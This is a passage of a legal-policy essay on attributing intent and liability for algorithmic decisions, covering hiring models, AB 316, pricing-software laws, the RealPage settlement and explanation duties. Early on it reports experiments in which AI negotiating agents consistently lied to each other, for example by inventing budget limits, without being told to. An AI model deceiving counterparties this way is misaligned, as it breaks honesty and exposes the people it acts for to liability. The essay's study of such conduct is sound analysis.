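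Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents show the signs from which courts infer intent in people. In the first, an agent had to build a web service with a login system while the test environment introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal in 50 trials, and it almost never repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when all four types of fault occurred together, apparently because small repairs could not work and the agent had to start again with a new design.

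In the second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer's instructions were to minimise cost, keep flexibility and obtain the source code. The seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Every negotiation ended in agreement. The agents consistently misled each other, for example by inventing budget limits, although their instructions had not suggested such tactics.

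The negotiations are more useful evidence because the agents, like Bathaee's imaginary trading network, adopted a potentially unlawful method that nobody had requested. A company that authorises such an agent to negotiate might reasonably have to answer for its lies, as it generally would for a human negotiator's. The first experiment mainly shows that an agent pursues the goal it was given. Even a result of zero in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, also built and ran both experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human guidance, so the results need independent checking.

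The parcel company's model is harder to fit into this framework because it only scores applications and meets no obstacles. An expert could create an obstacle by removing graduation dates, retraining the model and checking whether it still rejected older people. It probably would, by using the length of their careers instead. But it would do so because age helps to predict retirement, and any accurate model trained for the same purpose would probably behave similarly.

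If a court treated that persistence as intent, an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination whenever age was correlated with what the employer wanted to predict. The result would be close to a disparate impact claim with heavier penalties. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court distinguished decisions based on age from decisions based on a factor that is merely correlated with it, such as years of service.

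Gervais and Nay address another objection, that a system whose intent counts in court is effectively a legal person. They reply that a finding of intent would apply only to the legal question at hand, leave people or companies liable, and give the system no rights. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the Third Circuit treated an algorithm's video recommendations as TikTok's own expression without treating the algorithm as a person.

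### Bathaee's sliding scale

Bathaee would make the legal test depend on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it. If a person makes the decision with AI's help, the ordinary intent requirement would remain, and blind reliance on a system the person can't understand could be evidence of wilful blindness or another unlawful state of mind. If the system acts alone, the company would be liable for negligence in testing or deploying it, and perhaps strictly liable in the most dangerous settings.

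The standard for systems that act alone resembles the rules for employers who carelessly hire or supervise staff. Bathaee traces the underlying idea to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that a tavern keeper was liable if his servant sold a customer bad wine. The keeper had given the servant a "general command" to sell wine, even though he had not ordered that particular sale.

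Suppose a recruiter at the parcel company reads the model's scores and makes the final decision. If she notices that hardly anyone with a long career gets through and keeps following scores she can't explain, her conduct is evidence of at least recklessness, and the law attributes her state of mind to the company. If the model sends rejections with no recruiter involved, the court would instead ask how well the company had tested, limited and monitored it.

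A company could exploit the difference by paying a recruiter to approve 400 rejections an hour. It could then argue that the ordinary intent requirement applies because a human made every decision. Bathaee argues that blind reliance may itself prove the necessary state of mind, but this argument works poorly if the recruiter never suspected anything. A court could address the problem more directly by treating such a brief review as no supervision.

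### California's AB 316

California has addressed part of the problem through *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's sponsor cited cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

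The first version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) contained the ban without exceptions. The final text preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets a defendant show that someone else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

In a California civil suit, the parcel company therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the model learned on its own to reject older people. But the applicant must still prove every element of her claim, including intent if she claims intentional discrimination. AB 316 allows the company to dispute that element by arguing that nobody there meant to reject older people. The statute does not attribute the model's conduct, or any state of mind, to the company.

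Courts will also have to separate autonomy from foreseeability. AB 316 bars a company from arguing that its model acted by itself, but the company may still argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the model would do. An engineer's testimony that the model developed an unexpected strategy could support both arguments. The parcel company can also blame the vendor's design, and the vendor can blame the company's employment records. AB 316 should therefore matter most in negligence and product liability cases, where a defendant might otherwise argue that the system's independent choice broke the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the injury.

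### Liability without fault

Holding a company responsible for its software when nobody was at fault could discourage it from using software that does more good than harm. The approaches differ in how well they protect a careful company. The table shows how each would probably treat the parcel company if the model made the decisions alone.

| Approach | The company never compared rejection rates by age | The company tested competently but missed the pattern |
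|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attribution | No intent | No intent |
| Diamantis, including the extended corporate mind | Knowledge likely, intent possible | Knowledge and intent possible |
| Ayres and Balkin, reasonable care | At fault | Not at fault |
| Gervais and Nay | Intent possible | Intent possible |
| Bathaee | Negligent | Not negligent |

Testing an algorithm helps a company under Ayres and Balkin's standard of care and Bathaee's negligence test, because both examine what people did. Gervais and Nay's factors mostly describe the system and its setting, so a careful company could still face a finding of intent. Diamantis's approach could produce the same result if a court treated the company as knowing whatever its data could reveal.

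How much this would discourage useful software depends on what the company must pay. Suppose the hiring model is worth $1.5m to the parcel company, but even after careful testing there is a 10% chance that it will cost older applicants $10m in lost pay. The expected harm is $1m, so a company that had to compensate the applicants in full would still use the model. If courts attributed intent to the company and doubled the award, its expected cost would be $2m, and it would abandon the model even though the benefit exceeds the expected harm.

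But few rejected applicants learn why an employer turned them down. If successful claims covered only half of the lost pay, doubling the award would bring the expected cost back to $1m. The case against doubling is therefore strongest where victims can easily discover the harm and sue.

Bathaee opposes general strict liability partly because companies can't insure against harm they can't foresee, so strict liability would favour large firms that can absorb a loss. This concern is serious for new systems with no record of claims, but it should weaken as claims accumulate, because insurers need to estimate the average cost of accidents, not predict how each one will happen.

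Under respondeat superior, companies are already liable for employees who break the rules despite good training and supervision. Many scholars, including Diamantis, think this doctrine goes too far and leads companies to spend wastefully on compliance, so the comparison with employees is a poor argument for applying the whole doctrine to algorithms. But it does show that a company currently gains a legal advantage by replacing a recruiter with a model.

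Criminal punishment needs a stronger justification than compensation does. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector took spent bomb casings from an Air Force range, believing the military had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for stealing government property because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether he had criminal intent. If the law treated a company as intending everything its software did, prosecutors would have to prove only what the software did, and crimes that require intent would become strict-liability crimes.

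Diamantis's control-and-benefit test avoids this result because prosecutors would still have to prove a culpable state of mind separately. Gervais and Nay also would not base criminal guilt on a system's functional intent. They would ask whether the people who deployed the system consciously disregarded a serious risk, and they argue that published evidence of how AI agents behave makes it harder to claim ignorance of such risks. Where nobody was aware of the risk, they think civil or regulatory penalties will often be more suitable.

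## Rules that do not require intent or agreement

A legislature can remove the need to prove a company's state of mind by regulating what the company does. It can prohibit the use of certain data, or require companies to keep records or give reasons for a decision. Many of the newest American rules cover pricing software, though some still depend on an agreement or on what the company knew.

### California's AB 325

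AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and amends the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust statute. It applies to "common pricing algorithms" in every industry. Troutman's *Algorithmic Accountability* defines a common pricing algorithm as a methodology that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. The methodology need not involve AI. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the law has no exception for public data, so software that reads only advertised prices can qualify.

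Under the California law, a company may use a common pricing algorithm unless it does so as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coerces someone else into following the algorithm's recommendations. An early version of the bill went further, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. It prohibited a company from using such an algorithm if the company knew or should have known that another company used it for similar products. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a hotel could have broken the law just by failing to ask its vendor who else used the software. Industry associations opposed the bill. By July 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Cartwright Act* (2025) described the bill as clarifying that companies may not use a common pricing algorithm to further a price-fixing conspiracy, though there was already little doubt about that. Mondaq's *California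 Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the final law may not prohibit much that was legal before.

The rule on coercion is the exception because it requires no agreement. The statute doesn't define "coerce", but Alston & Bird (2025) reads the legislative materials as covering conduct that penalises firms for declining a recommended price. A vendor that cancelled a hotel's licence for ignoring its recommendations would probably be liable. Cendyn's alleged practice of scoring hotels on how often they overrode its software is harder to classify, since a bad score is a penalty only if it has consequences. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), the rule is unlikely to apply to companies that merely use the software.

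AB 325 makes secrecy less useful mainly by changing what a complaint must contain. Plaintiffs must allege a plausible conspiracy, but they no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. The new standard applies to all conspiracy claims under the Cartwright Act, though Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) notes that federal courts hearing such claims might not adopt it. In a California state court, hotel guests who couldn't see inside a vendor's software would have a better chance of reaching discovery, but they would still have to prove the agreement afterwards.

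### New York and Connecticut

New York's law covers only residential rents but goes further than California's. Rosen (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, reports that it took effect on 15 December 2025 and treats a landlord as having made an unlawful agreement if the landlord sets rents by relying on software that performs a "coordinating function". Such software collects information from several landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other lease terms. A tenant does not have to show that the landlords agreed on anything. JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* adds that a landlord may break the law by using a recommendation as a basis for the rent, even without adopting it.

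However, the landlord must act "knowingly or with reckless disregard". This most naturally means that the landlord must know that the software performs a coordinating function, or ignore a serious risk that it does. Suppose the owner of 40 flats in Albany buys software that "uses market data" and never wonders where the data come from. Like the incurious hospital, she is careless but probably not reckless. If a tenants' group writes to tell her that the vendor pools landlords' records and she renews the licence without checking, she is probably reckless. Secrecy therefore still protects some landlords under New York's law, but the model's complexity does not, because nobody has to explain how it arrived at a rent.

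A separate provision applies to anyone, which could include the vendor, who knowingly or recklessly facilitates an agreement among landlords not to compete. Private plaintiffs may be able to recover triple damages and legal fees, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025).

Connecticut's HB 8002 bars anyone from using a "revenue management device" to set rents or occupancy levels. Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut Passes State Antitrust Statute* (2026) describes it as the first state law to limit its ban to software that uses nonpublic information about competitors.

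| | California | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets covered | All | Residential rents | Residential rents |
| What a claimant must prove besides use of the software | A conspiracy or coercion | Knowledge or reckless disregard | That it used competitors' nonpublic data |
| Does public competitor data count? | Yes | Yes | No |

Connecticut's approach leaves the least room for arguments about state of mind. Disputes are mostly about which data went into the software, and experts can usually settle that from its code and records, as they did in *Mach v. Yardi Systems*. But a vendor can avoid the ban by switching to advertised rents. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, programs learned to collude by observing only each other's prices, and any petrol station or hotel can see its competitors' prices.

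New York's definition has a different gap. It covers software that recommends rents, so a vendor could collect and analyse the same data and give each landlord a chart of local rents without a recommendation. California's definition would probably cover the chart, because it includes anything that influences a price, but a plaintiff would have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. None of the three laws does much about two competitors whose separate programs independently learn to keep prices high. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that AB 325 does not affect a company's proprietary pricing tools.

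### RealPage's First Amendment challenge

RealPage sued New York's attorney general in November 2025, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting lawful advice. The company said the law discriminates by content, viewpoint and speaker, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap. The attorney general replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct, not speech, and that a landlord's use of the recommendations creates a hub-and-spoke arrangement (MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026)).

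On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the rule against landlords relying on such software. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech, even though software generates them. A state may restrict commercial speech only if the restriction reasonably fits the state's goals, and she found that New York's probably did not. She called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she considered RealPage only "marginally" likely to win. New York has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request. The rest of the law is not blocked (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

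The ruling is preliminary, but it puts laws that restrict recommendations at greater risk than laws that restrict data. New York's ban is hard to defend when the software uses only publicly available rents. Connecticut could argue that its ban prevents landlords from exchanging confidential information, which antitrust law has long restricted. If broad bans fail, states may have to rely on laws like California's, which mostly require proof of an agreement and so give companies more to gain from secrecy.

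RealPage's argument could also cause vendors trouble in other cases, because a vendor that claims its software's recommendations are constitutionally protected speech will find it awkward to tell another court that the software, not the company, made them.

### The RealPage judgment as design regulation

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage regulates the company's software itself. A federal judge in North Carolina has approved the settlement, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 19 May 2026). The terms resemble Harrington's proposal to prohibit particular pricing rules, but they apply only to RealPage and mostly restrict the data its software may use.

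The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, distinguishes between running the software and training it. When the software runs, it uses facts about a particular building to recommend a rent. At this stage it generally may not use nonpublic data from buildings with other owners, because those data would reveal what competitors are doing now. However, if a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may fill the gap with data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It may not give the same data to two competitors in the same area. RealPage may also make limited use of survey data that it collected before 30 September 2024.

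In the earlier training stage, RealPage uses past leases to build models that predict, for example, whether a tenant will renew. It may train these models on other owners' nonpublic data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease. A one-year lease that begins on 1 March 2026 therefore stays out of the training data until it ends in 2027. Data at least 16 months old count as inactive even if a longer lease is still running. This exception matters little because only about 7% of leases last more than a year.

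RealPage can use other owners' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. Its existing models must not distinguish between places within the same state, and any new ones trained on nonpublic data must not distinguish between places anywhere in the country. It must also retrain its existing models to comply.

Other terms concern the software's features. The government had alleged that "guardrails" in the software overrode the models in ways that pushed rents up. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) requires any limit on changes in the recommended rent to be symmetrical, so a landlord who lets it rise by up to 5% must also let it fall by up to 5%. RealPage may not discourage landlords from overriding a recommendation or reward them for accepting one. If software accepts recommendations automatically, each landlord must set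 the limits individually.

RealPage will pay a monitor to check compliance for three years, and the government can extend that term by up to 18 months. The monitor can inspect the source code, interview staff and obtain documents showing how RealPage trains its models.

Opacity helps RealPage much less under these terms than in a lawsuit. The monitor only has to find out which data went into the software and which features it has, so it doesn't matter if nobody can explain why the model recommended $1,900 for a particular flat. But the monitor's reports generally stay within the government, so a renter who sues a landlord can't count on seeing them.

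The judgment's main weakness is that competing landlords may still use the same models, trained partly on one another's old leases. The age rule for lease data stops a landlord from learning what a competitor will charge this month, but a model could still learn a general strategy, such as tolerating a few empty flats to keep rents high, and recommend it to everyone. The judgment limits this by forbidding RealPage to reduce a building's target number of leases, but it can't rule out every strategy a model might learn. The Justice Department received eight public comments and defended the deal in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). If the judgment proves inadequate within five years, the department can ask the court for further relief. States including North Carolina are continuing their own case, WSOC-TV reports.

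The RealPage judgment leaves open the problem that a landlord may prefer not to ask how its software works, which settlements with landlords address. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) with Willow Bridge, a property manager, requires the company to obtain a certificate from any vendor other than RealPage that the product meets the data rules. Pinnacle, another manager, must accept a monitor if it uses such a product without a certificate. Its relevant staff must also declare under penalty of perjury that they haven't used competitors' sensitive data to set rents, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). A false certificate would still mislead the landlord, but the landlord no longer gains anything by not asking.

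These settlements bind only the companies that signed them. A vendor that has never faced such a suit can keep using current confidential data until a plaintiff or regulator discovers the practice.

### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act applies to companies generally and does not require an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against invitations to collude that nobody accepted. In 2010, for example, U-Haul settled allegations that it had invited Budget, a rival truck-rental company, to raise prices with it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act did not apply because Budget had not agreed.

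It is less clear whether section 5 covers companies that separately adopt software and end up with high prices. In *du Pont*, four makers of petrol additives gave customers advance notice of price rises and promised them the best price offered to anyone. The FTC thought these practices made it easier to avoid competition. The appeals court overturned the FTC's order because the agency had shown neither that the companies had an anticompetitive purpose nor that they lacked a legitimate reason for the practices.

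Showing that a company lacked a legitimate reason doesn't require proof of intent, but a company can easily offer such a reason. The petrol chain that installed a program it knew would keep prices high could say that it chose the most profitable program. The FTC would have to show that the extra profit came from avoiding competition rather than from better forecasts. That would be harder without the chain's test results. A 2022 FTC policy statement lists practices that facilitate tacit coordination as possible violations, but it does not bind courts.

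Even if the FTC won, it would ordinarily obtain only an order to stop. Private plaintiffs can't sue under section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ended the commission's main method of recovering money for consumers in federal court. The chain might therefore keep what it had earned before the order. Section 5 can apply without an agreement, but it does little to deter a company that expects the FTC to take years to discover its conduct.

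### Lost efficiencies and uncertain effects on rents

Rules that ignore intent also restrict companies that meant no harm. RealPage described New York's law as a threat to routine data-driven tools. The Home Builders and Remodelers Association of Connecticut opposed an earlier Connecticut bill, arguing that it would hurt small landlords who use pricing software in a competitive market (Connecticut Public, 2025). A company with 200 buildings can estimate demand from its past leases, but the owner of one new building has none to use. A ban on all shared data would therefore favour the larger company. The RealPage judgment addresses this objection fairly well by letting new buildings use data from distant ones.

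The benefits of the rules depend on how much the software raised rents, and the evidence is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using pricing software raised rents faster in booms and cut them faster in downturns, which is what better forecasting would produce. But a model in which landlords maximise their joint profits fitted the rents better than one in which each landlord maximises its own. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each of 4.2 million flats, or roughly $1.3bn a year in total. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at about $70 a month for each affected flat and $3.8bn a year in total.

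Both estimates rely on assumptions about how renters choose between buildings and how landlords would have set prices without the software. If those assumptions are wrong, some of what looks like coordination could be the result of better forecasting. This uncertainty is a stronger argument against banning all recommendations than against banning the use of competitors' current confidential data, because landlords could still forecast demand from their own records and public rents.

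### Reasons for refusing credit

Laws about individual decisions usually require explanations but let the company choose its model. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons, or to tell the applicant how to request them, regardless of the lender's intent.

The CFPB's 2022 warning that complexity is no excuse was only guidance, and the agency has since withdrawn much of its guidance from that period. The duty still binds lenders, however, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. The CFPB's 2026 revision of the regulation left the duty in place.

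The official commentary on Regulation B describes one way to choose the reasons for denying credit. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 40 points for income, where the average is 55, and 20 for length of credit history, where the average is 50. The shortfalls are 15 and 30, so credit history is the main reason and income the next. This is easy with a scorecard. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so the lender has to estimate the contributions with a tool such as SHAP, and two tools may produce different reasons. A lender that gives inaccurate reasons has broken the rule even if it trusted the tool.

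Still, a lender with an opaque model can often comply. The notice may say "length of credit history" without explaining how that factor counted against the applicant or why it predicts default. Such a notice won't reveal whether the lender chose its data in order to exclude Black borrowers.

The penalties are also modest. In a class action, punitive damages under the Act can't exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less, though the lender also owes any proven losses and legal fees. In the earlier expected-liability calculation, the lender had a net gain of $5.8m from opacity, and it would still gain $5.3m if it were certain to pay the maximum punitive damages. A regulator can seek larger penalties, but the duty to give reasons discourages opacity mostly when someone actively enforces it.

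### Explanations and logs in the EU

EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. In *CK v. Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the mobile phone case also known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the company must explain intelligibly how it actually used the applicant's data to reach the result, and that providing a complex formula is not enough.

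The court suggested that the company might satisfy this duty by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. A deployer can find this out by altering the model's inputs, so it can comply even if the model is opaque, but it can't cite that opacity as a reason to refuse an explanation. This explanation would also help a claimant more than the American notice does, because a claimant who learns that a different postcode would have changed the outcome has evidence that postcode may be a proxy for race.

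A company might try to escape the duty by having an employee approve each decision. The court made this harder in *SCHUFA* (2023) by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including most systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. These systems must automatically record events while they operate, and providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

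These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements for such systems to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a separate part of the Act, but it depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

The logs should make it easier to show which version of a model processed an application and when. They need not record the reasons for the model's output, and if a claimant sues after seven months, the company may already have lawfully deleted the logs. Ordinary pricing software for hotels, petrol or flats is not on the high-risk list.

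### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to carry out regular impact assessments. A lender that never tested its model could have broken the law even if it neither intended nor suspected any discrimination.

The legislature postponed that law and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 and drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. A company must tell the people affected when it uses an automated system to materially influence a decision about, for example, a job, a loan or housing. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days. They can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human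 review.

Businesses had objected that the 2024 law was expensive and vague. The new law is easier to follow, but it gives companies less reason to avoid opaque models. A lender can accurately tell an applicant that an automated score was the main factor in its decision without knowing why the score was low. The human review may help an applicant whose file contained a mistake, but a reviewer who sees only the unexplained score has little basis for overturning the decision.
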